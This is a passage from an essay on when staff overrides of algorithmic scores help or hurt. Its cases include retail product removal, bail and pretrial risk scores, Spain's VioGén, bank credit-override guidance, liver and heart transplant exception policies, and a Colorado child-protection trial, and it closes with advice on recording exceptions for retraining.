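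### Where discretion pays

A company with thousands of similar decisions can test discretion directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, reports such a test at a car parts retailer. A software tool recommended which products to remove from which stores, and the retailer's merchants could overrule it. For 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and let the merchants decide in the rest. Because each product was in both groups of stores, the difference in profit measures the value of the merchants' discretion.

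Overall, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on products that were mature or in decline. This is probably because past sales are little help in predicting a growing product's future, while a mature product has years of records that the tool can use better than a person can.

The evidence for a difference between product stages is stronger than the evidence for an overall loss, which was only borderline significant in some of the researchers' checks. The merchants' advantage on growing products shrank sharply when the researchers limited the influence of extreme profits, so much of it probably came from a few very profitable products.

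In the other car parts experiment, described earlier, people's adjustments to stock forecasts raised profits. The decisions were different, and in both cases people helped most with products for which old sales figures were a poor guide, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The retailer could therefore let merchants override the tool for growing products and follow the tool for the others. It would need to define "growing" from sales records, since merchants might otherwise apply the label to whatever they wanted to keep. It should also keep testing the rule in a few stores, because it would have chosen the rule after seeing which products did well.

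### How many overrides to allow

Some institutions limit the number of overrides, which makes staff compare each override with others they might want to make later. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how someone with a fixed number of overrides should use them.

In their model, two households compete for one place in each period. The default gives it to the needier household, but a caseworker can spend an override to give it to the other if that household would benefit more. She should do so when

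gain now ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1),

where *τ* is the number of periods left, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total benefit she can expect from a given position. The right-hand side is what she loses by entering the next period with one override fewer.

Suppose a staff member has one exception left and two weeks to use it. In half of all weeks, no exception would help. The table compares two patterns of gains, in percentage points added to the chance that a place produces a graduate.

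| | Gains are all alike | Gains are occasionally huge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a week when an exception would help | 10 points | 4 points nine times in ten, 64 points one time in ten |
| Average gain from waiting a week | 5 points | 5 points |
| When to use the exception this week | For any gain | Only for a 64-point gain |
| Chance of using it this week | 50% | 5% |

The average gain is the same in both columns, but waiting for a broken leg is worthwhile in the right-hand column. Doubling every gain would also double the value of waiting, so the ideal caseworker would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides, provided that the distribution of possible gains keeps the same basic shape when shifted or stretched. How often she overrides depends on that shape, not on the size of the gains. An office that uses its overrides more slowly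 than another therefore doesn't necessarily have less important cases.

In the model, the caseworker sees each gain correctly. Real staff often don't, and a limit may lead them to save their overrides for the people they feel most strongly about. A quota can also encourage overrides. In the last period, the model's caseworker will use any remaining override for even the smallest gain, because it will be worthless afterwards. Real staff with overrides left at the end of the year may likewise be quicker to decide that an applicant deserves one.

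Pokharel and colleagues studied homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers between 2008 and 2014 placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers relied on professional judgment and had no formula to override, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to the placements and counted each placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. The baseline is therefore the caseworkers' own usual practice.

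Vacancies seemed to affect these overrides. After weeks when about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) left transitional housing, caseworkers had 19% lower odds of sending a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. Their odds of choosing transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter were 10% higher, though that result was borderline. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in November or December.

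We would expect this if caseworkers were rationing overrides with fairly similar gains. But anyone watching vacancies would behave much the same way, and households that have waited all weekend may differ from those that arrive midweek. Pokharel and colleagues call the calendar results descriptive. They also couldn't observe how much any household gained, so the data don't show whether the overrides were good or whether a limit would improve them.

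Staff can also get around a limit. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in decisions about defendants awaiting trial, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there calculate a risk score and pass on its recommendation to release or detain. This score is not the Virginia sentencing score that Stevenson and Doleac studied. State guidelines tell officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations, but an officer can leave a recommendation unchanged and argue against it in a written explanation to the court.

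Officers can also change the inputs. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, the officer would "go back and play with" the entries for employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. An agency that counts only formal overrides would miss these changes, just as the transplant network's records left out offers that staff made by text message.

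A fixed ceiling on overrides can tempt staff to use up their allowance or hide what they do. Nobody knows in advance how often in a year staff will have decisive information that the algorithm lacks. It therefore seems safer for the limit to prompt a review than to block further overrides.

### How American banks counted overrides

Banks have used credit scores for longer than most institutions have used risk models, and their regulators had to decide what counts as too many overrides. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) set out guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. It distinguished three reasons for an override:

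- *policy*, when management has set a special rule for certain applications;
- *information*, when staff know something the model lacks, for example that the applicant keeps large deposits at the bank;
- *intuition*, or "gut feeling".

A *low-side override* approves an applicant who scored below the cutoff, and a *high-side override* refuses one who scored above it. The OCC recommended dividing the number of each by the number of applicants on that side of the cutoff. Suppose 700 applicants score above the cutoff and 300 below, and staff refuse 35 of the 700 and approve 30 of the 300. The high-side rate is then 5% and the low-side rate is 10%. If the bank divided both numbers by all 1,000 applicants, it would get 3.5% and 3%, and would wrongly conclude that staff were more willing to refuse applicants above the cutoff than to approve those below it.

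Some banks sent applicants in a middle band, say from 190 to 210 points, to an analyst and left those applicants out of the override count. The OCC thought this was wrong and told banks to use the top of the band, 210 in this example, as the cutoff for the analysis. Otherwise the figures would omit the applicants on whom staff used the most judgment.

The guidance called for each bank to set its own maximum override rates, track overrides by reason, and phase out those that had not proved effective. It recognized that rates might rise for a while after a bank introduced a new scoring system. It also called for banks to specify who could override a score and when, partly because overrides can hide discrimination. If a bank follows the score alone, two applicants with different scores are in different positions. Once it makes exceptions, examiners can ask why it approved one low-scoring applicant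 and refused another, from a legally protected group, who scored about as well.

Tracking works much better for low-side overrides, because they become loans and the bank eventually sees who repays. (The OCC put the usual wait at up to 18 to 24 months.) A high-side override produces no loan, so the bank never sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. A bank that reviews only its loan book will find loans it should have refused but not loans it should have made, and its staff may learn that refusing people is the safe choice.

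On 17 April 2026 the OCC withdrew this guidance and, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced it and several other documents with guidance issued jointly with two other banking regulators. The joint guidance, published by the Federal Reserve as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not address overriding an individual applicant's score. It advises banks to compare models' predictions with outcomes and, where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, to test that judgment in the same way. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

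Any institution can still use the old definitions, which are clearer about overrides than anything in the replacement.

### Letting staff raise a risk level but not lower it

A rule can also limit the direction of an override. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again by the same man. An officer completes a form, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. The officer can raise the level but not lower it, according to a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The poster covers the forms used before the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new protocol, which may have changed the rule.

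Officers seem to have used this power rarely. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the level the formula set in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives the same figure. The figure is old, and the forms have changed since.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes officers as trusting the score in most cases despite warning signs, an example of *automation bias*, or relying too much on a system's output. The 95% figure doesn't establish this by itself, because officers would also leave most levels unchanged if most were right. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding out what happened to women whose levels officers left unchanged although the file contained a serious warning.

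The argument for a one-way rule, which lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it, is that wrongly lowering a level can do much more harm than wrongly raising one. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), women at the lower levels received mainly follow-up calls, while higher levels brought patrols and tracking of the aggressor, and the most extreme cases could bring 24-hour surveillance. An officer who wrongly lowers a level may therefore leave a woman without protection when she needs it. The rule also stops officers from reducing a woman's protection because they doubt her story.

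However, raising some women's level can harm others if the police have no extra staff. Suppose 100 women are at a level that brings patrols, and each has a 10% chance of another attack without them. The patrols prevent half of those attacks, or five. Officers then raise 30 more women, whose chance is 5%, to the same level. If total patrol hours stay the same, patrol time per woman falls to 77% of what it was. If protection falls in proportion, the patrols prevent about 38% of 11.5 expected attacks, or 4.4. Under these assumptions, raising more women to that level prevents more attacks overall only if their average risk is higher than that of the women already there.

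The calculation would favor the officers more if most of the benefit came from the first few patrols, or if the police could hire more people. But an inflated level would still take up police resources, because each of the four levels carries mandatory protection measures under the new protocol, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025).

A rule that only lets officers raise the level also prevents them from acting on evidence of lower risk, such as confirmation that the man has moved to another continent. Staff may need little encouragement to be cautious, since Ontario's assessors could override in either direction and nearly always raised the level.

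If the institution thinks a missed attack is far worse than a wasted patrol, it can lower the cutoff for everyone, which protects women whose officers notice nothing unusual. It can then make it easy to raise a risk level and harder to lower one, for instance by requiring a confirmed fact and a second officer's agreement before any reduction. This keeps most of the protection while still letting officers act on evidence that a woman is in less danger.

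### Fear of blame

Staff also respond to what will happen to them if a case goes wrong. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a policy change in Kentucky that shows this. Judges already had a score that classed each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

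Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for the first group. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level.

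To separate the two effects, she looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. She compared the jump in judges' decisions there before and after the policy, and inferred that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, although judges could have learned almost nothing new from their scores.

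Her explanation is that a recommendation lets the judge share the blame. Suppose a judge considers being blamed for a released defendant's new crime ten times as bad as jailing someone, whether or not the jailing prevents a crime. The judge then releases people whose chance of a new crime is below 10%. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge has learned nothing about any defendant.

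The results fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may also have seen the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or found it easier to follow. Albright's abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". Under any of these explanations, adding a recommended action to a score does more than supply information, so an institution should choose the wording as carefully as the cutoff.

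Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The risk defendants posed presumably didn't rise and fall with the election. Misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

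The same fear can produce overrides. Some of Riley's pretrial officers recommended detention for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse even when the tool recommended release. One cited "the optics" of the charge and added that such defendants often had no criminal record. Another wanted the judge to make the release decision, so that a later crime couldn't "come back on pretrial". An officer who reasons like this may be right about a particular defendant, but the override is evidence only of how bad the publicity would be.

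A manager can look for fear of blame in the records by comparing people with the same score but different charges. If staff override mainly for notorious charges, and those defendants do no worse than others with the same score when a court releases them, the overrides probably reflect that fear. To reduce it, the manager can judge staff over many decisions and on the evidence they had at the time, instead of calling them in after each disaster. Requiring a second signature also spreads the blame, but if only overrides need one, staff will have another reason to follow the score.

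### Limits so tight that nobody can use what they know

An institution that distrusts discretion can restrict overrides too much. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. An earlier target had been 3%. The patients had private Medicare plans and were recovering from illness or injury.

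One percent of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could barely adjust a stay for a fall, an infection or a patient having no one at home. If it applied to the average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening someone else's.

The company replied that it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to decide coverage. It said coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

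If staff work to such a target, the institution also loses its means of finding out that the algorithm is wrong. Staff arrange for patients to leave on about the day it predicted, so its forecasts of length of stay look excellent. The record contains hardly any exceptions, which a reviewer could mistake for agreement. Useful evidence would come from outcomes the target doesn't control, such as whether patients return to hospital or can manage at home.

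### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

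The EU has postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including many in hiring, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, VioGén is probably a high-risk system because the police use it to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. But Martinez and colleagues describe its formulas as classical statistics, not AI, so someone could dispute whether the Act covers them. If it does, a rule against lowering the risk level is in tension with a right to "override or reverse" the output. The Act requires only that oversight be appropriate and proportionate, though, which might allow a one-way rule.

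The logs will help with some of the checks in earlier sections, such as recovering the score that staff saw. But Article 12 covers what the system did, and it doesn't generally require anyone to record why a person overrode the system or who lost out. Six months is also short, since a child welfare agency that waits two years to see whether a child enters foster care could lawfully have deleted the log by then.

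Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed tools seem acceptable. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The evidence on overrides gives him a good deal of support. The bail judges had full authority to reject the algorithm's recommendation, and an estimated nine in ten still did worse than the algorithm would have.

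## Turning repeated exceptions into a better ranking

An override changes one decision, but when staff keep giving the same reason for their overrides, the institution can check whether the reason is sound and apply the answer to every case. If the reason holds up, it should become an input to the model or a written rule; otherwise, it should stop counting as grounds for an exception. Either way, staff have fewer cases to decide at their own discretion.

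### From a reason to an input

Suppose the training programme has pooled 200 exceptions, all for applicants with a 40% forecast. In 100 of them, the applicant had left a clashing job after sending in the form, and 60 of those people finished. The other 100 had made a good impression at interview, and 41 finished. Luck can't easily explain the first result, while the second is close to the model's forecast. Even allowing for luck, a good impression justified adding at most about ten percentage points to the forecast, and these applicants needed twenty to match the people they displaced. The programme should stop accepting impressions as a reason to admit people this far below the cutoff, and should ask every applicant about changes in working hours shortly before it decides.

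Asking everyone matters because staff chose which job-leavers to champion and may have picked the more promising ones. The programme should collect answers for a year and compare applicants with the same score before relying on the new question.

It should then let the model estimate how much the answer counts, because the same fact changes different applicants' chances by different amounts. A fact with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 raises a 40% chance to 60%, but a 5% chance only to about 11%. A flat bonus of 20 percentage points would badly overrate an applicant who started at 5%.

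A written rule suits reasons that a model can't learn from data. Some are aims, such as reserving places for one district. Others are decisive facts too rare to appear in the data, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

### How liver exceptions became rules

American liver transplants show how a recurring exception can become a rule, and how long it can take to get the rule right. Since 2002, a patient's place on the waiting list has depended mainly on the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the chance of dying within 90 days without a transplant. The original formula uses three blood tests:

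MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots. (*Impact of MELD Allocation System* prints the last number as 0.643, which must be a mistake, because *Racial Disparities in Candidates for Hepatocellular Carcinoma Liver Transplant* gives the range of scores as 6 to 40.) A patient with values of 2, 8 and 2 scores 29. A patient with liver cancer whose liver still works fairly well might have values of 1, 1.5 and 1.2, which give a score of 10.

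The second patient may be in more danger than his score of 10 suggests, because his tumour can grow until a transplant would no longer cure him. The formula has no input for tumours, so transplant centres can apply for *exception points*, which raise a patient's score. Centres applied for patients with liver cancer so often that the transplant network wrote a rule. From 2002, patients whose tumours stayed within set limits on size and number received extra points every three months.

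The rule gave cancer patients too much priority. Ruch, Wagler and colleagues (2022), in *Hepatocellular Carcinoma, Alpha Fetoprotein, and Liver Allocation for Transplantation*, report that 86% of patients with stage 1 cancers and 91% with stage 2 received a liver within three months of joining the list. Speed alone doesn't prove excessive priority, since urgent patients should get livers quickly. But according to *The impact of surging transplantation of alcohol-associated liver disease*, cancer patients were also less likely than others to die while waiting. *Fair is fair* reports that exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce, which is hard to explain by patients' needs.

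The network corrected the rule in stages.

| Date | Change for liver cancer patients |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | No extra points for six months, then a score of 28, rising every three months to at most 34 |
| 2017 | Patients with very high levels of a protein linked to aggressive tumours must bring them down before receiving points |
| 2019 | After six months, a score three points below the local median at transplant |
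| June 2022 | The median comes from the area around the donor's hospital instead of the patient's transplant centre |

The six-month delay also let doctors see which tumours grew quickly. Durkin, Kaplan and Bittermann (2020), in *T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma Exception Policies That Prolong Waiting Time*, found that the median wait from the first application for points to transplant rose from 169 days to 259. Patients received more treatment while they waited, and 58% had no visible tumour left on their last application, up from 36%. Pathologists who examined the removed livers found a smaller improvement, with at least one completely dead tumour in 24% of patients, up from 18%. Cancer returned at about the same pace as before, though researchers had followed the later patients for a median of only one year.

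Under a flat score, a patient with 28 points loses priority as other patients' scores rise. The 2019 change fixed this by tying cancer patients' scores to the median, which keeps them slightly behind the typical recipient. But the first version used each transplant centre's median, so similar patients at neighbouring hospitals could get different scores, and the network had to change it again.

The 2019 rule narrowed the gaps between regions, but cancer patients received fewer transplants, and in regions with long waits, more of them died waiting compared with other patients. A Canadian study, *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3*, reports lower mortality among people on the list who did not have cancer. We'd expect both effects when a rule moves livers from one group to another. To judge the rule, the network has to add up the results for both groups.

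In May 2019 a National Liver Review Board also replaced the regional boards that had ruled on exception requests. Requests that meet the standard cancer criteria go through automatically, and reviewers spend their time on the unusual ones. A single board with written guidance should make a patient's chances less likely to depend on region.

Reviewers need to decide on an exception before it takes effect, but in American heart transplants they often don't. According to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, more than a quarter of the patients whose hospitals asked for an exception received a heart before the board had received the application. Boards later refused the requests for 115 people who already had their hearts. More than 7,000 other potential recipients had been passed over for those hearts.

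*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* compares patients listed by exception with patients who qualified under the standard criteria. In the most urgent category, standard patients died on the waiting list at about 43 times the rate of the least urgent category, and exception patients at about 31 times that rate. The exception patients were therefore less urgent than the standard patients they joined, but far more urgent than standard patients in the next category down, whose death rate was 10 times the lowest. Most of the patients who were already waiting in another category when an exception moved them to the top came from that next category, so doctors may have identified people whom the criteria ranked too low. A new category between the two might suit these patients better than promotion to the top.

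Britain relies less on exceptions when allocating livers. *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation* explains that the British score includes the cause of a patient's liver disease. Patients with one of a few listed conditions that the score handles badly have a separate route, where they receive livers according to how long they have waited.

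### Finding where expert judgment still helps

Some good reasons resist being turned into inputs, because the expert can't say what she noticed or nobody has a way to record it. The institution can then look for the kinds of case in which her judgment adds something, and use it only there. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, offer a method:

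1. Decide which models the institution could realistically use, for example all decision trees that ask up to three questions about each case.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of those models can usefully predict the outcome.
3. In each group, check whether the expert's judgments still go with the outcomes.
4. Where they do, work out from past cases how far her judgment should move the forecast. In the other groups, treat everyone alike.
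5. Test the result on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.

In the second step, a group qualifies if |Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* for every model *f* on the list, where *X* is the recorded facts, *Y* is the outcome, and *α* is a small tolerance. In practice, the groups are bands of forecasts, such as 40% to 50%, and software keeps improving the forecast until no model on the list can substantially improve it within any band.

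This avoids a problem with the pair-swapping test, which needs people with identical records. Even with only nine facts about each patient, the researchers' 2,893 emergency patients fell into 669 sets of identical records, most of them tiny. The new method needed only seven groups, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the expert predicts well within a group, she may have private information, or she may be using recorded facts in a way that three-question trees can't. In that case, a more flexible model might predict as well without her.

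The researchers prove how much the expert's judgment is worth within a group:

error with the expert + 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² ≤ error of any model on the list + 2*α*

*Ŷ* is the expert's forecast, and the errors are average squared errors. Suppose no model can distinguish between 100 applicants, and each is given a 50% chance of finishing. An interviewer expects 50 of them to finish. Of those, 35 do, and so do 15 of the other 50. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the squared error should fall by at least 4 × 0.10², or 0.04. If the programme forecasts 70% for the first 50 people and 30% for the rest, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

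### What the method gained in two hospital studies

The researchers tried this on the 3,617 emergency patients with stomach or bowel bleeding from their earlier study, setting aside 724 for the final test. Doctors' decisions to admit were still associated with bad outcomes within the groups. But using those decisions reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance.

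They also looked at rules that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the doctor. With seven groups, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 such rules. One of them leaves the choice to doctors for only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had bad outcomes and 53.6% of the others, whereas doctors alone admitted 99.7% and 77.0%. In a test set of this size, that means roughly 100 fewer needless admissions, but seven more patients with bad outcomes sent home.

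I doubt that selective use of doctors explains much of this. Across all patients, admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 2 did nearly as well without any doctor's opinion. The researchers also compared the rules on the test patients themselves, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. They warn that guidelines call for catching at least 99% of bad outcomes, which this rule doesn't do.

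A companion paper gives a clearer picture of what expert judgment can add. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, used 500 chest X-rays that eight models and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But for 148 of the patients, every model said the lung had collapsed, and here the radiologists could tell some of the patients apart. The published percentages imply these counts:

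| Who answered | Collapsed lungs found, of 106 | Other patients cleared, of 42 | Correct answers, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists' answers were informative, but letting them decide would have barely changed the number of mistakes or even increased it. It would be better to treat their answers as evidence. When the first radiologist said a lung was fine, the chance of collapse fell from 72% to 49%, which might justify another scan but not sending the patient home.

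These radiologists had only the X-ray, so they had no private information. The test counted the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which may favour people trained to read X-rays the same way. It also used only the models' yes-or-no answers, so a finer score from the same models might have separated some of these patients too.

To use the method, a training programme would need staff forecasts for ordinary applicants as well as exceptions, and outcomes for people in every group. The second requirement is harder to meet where outcomes are known only for the people chosen.

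### A trial in child protection

A field experiment in Colorado raises the possibility that institutions should sometimes withhold information from a model, though they usually try to give it more over time. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool like Allegheny's scored each child's risk of entering foster care, mostly from the family's history with child protection. It did not use the new allegation, which the teams heard in full.

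From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose the households for which teams could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers then used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment into an index of harm. When the score was available, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Admissions involving injuries fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, though that result alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The share of children with the worst records fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. The researchers had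 chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them or the comparison of the worst records. The evidence for a benefit is therefore decent but not overwhelming.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families, or more of the families with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When a team had seen the score, the children it decided not to investigate came to less harm later. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. Perhaps teams with the score didn't have to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to what was new.

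The law didn't allow decisions based on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done by itself. Using assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found that it would probably have done no better than the teams with the score. Forcing teams to investigate the highest scores would also have gained little. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it.

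### Whether to give the model every fact

Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool's narrow inputs helped. The workers knew that the tool summarised history and that they had to judge the new allegation themselves. This fits the online experiment in which people predicted better once they knew which inputs an algorithm used. If a model already included the allegation, workers might count it twice.

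The case for giving the model every useful fact is that people weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next, while a formula weighs it consistently. Leaving a fact out so that staff have something to contribute means accepting their inconsistency.

The Colorado trial can't settle this because it compared a narrow tool with no tool. Grimon and Mills accept that a model with richer data might do better than the teams did. The full model is better if staff would lose more by weighing the fact themselves than by overriding a tool without keeping track of what it includes. An agency could measure this by randomly giving some teams the narrow score and others the full one, keeping the number of investigations equal, and comparing hospital records afterwards. If the law allows, a third group of cases should follow the full score without any override.

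Until someone runs that trial, I lean towards adding any fact that staff can record reliably before the decision. The early study of electroshock treatment is a good precedent because staff supplied the ratings and a formula added them up. For facts that nobody can record in time, such as a frightened voice on the telephone, a narrow model with a clear list of its inputs seems better.

### What a retrained model can learn from overrides

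The institution will eventually refit its model to recent records, which past overrides will have shaped. The new model can then learn the staff's preferences as if they were facts about applicants.

Suppose 200 applicants are each correctly forecast to have a 40% chance of finishing, and half of them went to the same school as the staff. In each half, 40 people have a promised job and a 70% chance of finishing, while the other 60 have a 20% chance. For applicants from their old school, staff ring employers to check who really has a job promised and admit those 40, of whom 28 finish. From the other half, staff admit 40 people at random without making any calls, and 16 finish. If nobody records the calls, the data show only a completion rate of 70% for the old school and 40% for everyone else.

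A model fitted to these records will forecast about 70% for the next applicant from that school, above the 60% cutoff, although her real chance is still 40%. The staff's favouritism is now part of the baseline, so it will no longer appear in the log of overrides. If staff had instead admitted old schoolmates without checking and been choosy about everyone else, the new model would underestimate the chances of applicants from that school.

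The risk is more direct when the predicted outcome is a staff decision. The Colorado tool predicts removals to foster care, so if staff removed children from certain families too readily, those families' scores would rise. Grimon and Mills therefore checked the score against hospital records and found that children with higher scores came to more harm.

Help given after the decision can also bias a retrained model. If police officers raise some women's risk level and patrols then protect those women, the model may learn to treat the women's warning signs as harmless.

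Leaving the exceptions out of the data is tempting. *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* describes a model whose developers excluded candidates with exception points. That avoids mixing two kinds of score, but such a model has learned nothing about most liver cancer patients. Keeping the exceptions, with good records, is usually more useful. For each person chosen, the institution should store:

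- whether the place came from the ranking, an exception or a random draw, and the chance of selection if it was random;
- the fact behind any exception, with "not checked" kept separate from "checked and absent";
- any extra help the person received afterwards;
- an outcome that the staff did not decide, where one exists.

Records can't supply outcomes for people whom nobody chose, so the institution also needs some random selection. The training programme could fill 10 of its 300 places by lottery from the 200 applicants just below the cutoff. If their average chance is 50%, this costs about one graduate a year. When refitting the model, the programme should count each person drawn as 20, because each had a 1 in 20 chance. In general, the estimated completion rate is

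Σ(*y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*π*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* finished and 0 if not, and *π*ᵢ is that person's chance of selection. The formula fails if some people had no chance at all. After five years the programme would have 50 outcomes that no one's judgment had selected. That could expose an error as large as the one about the old school, but not a subtle one.

A larger institution can test exceptions directly. When a manager finds a proposed exception plausible but unproven, the institution can toss a coin to decide whether the place goes to the person proposed or to the person they would displace. Comparing the two groups' outcomes shows whether such exceptions are worthwhile. Distinguishing a 50% completion rate from a 60% one would take about 385 people in each group.

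Nobody should randomise decisions about a child in danger or a donated liver. The Colorado researchers instead randomised who saw the score and left every decision to the teams, which is easier to defend. An agency can also send a random sample of rejected reports to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision.

Before using a retrained model, the institution should list the people it moves across the cutoff. If they resemble the people staff used to favour, the institution should find out why before it adopts the new ranking.
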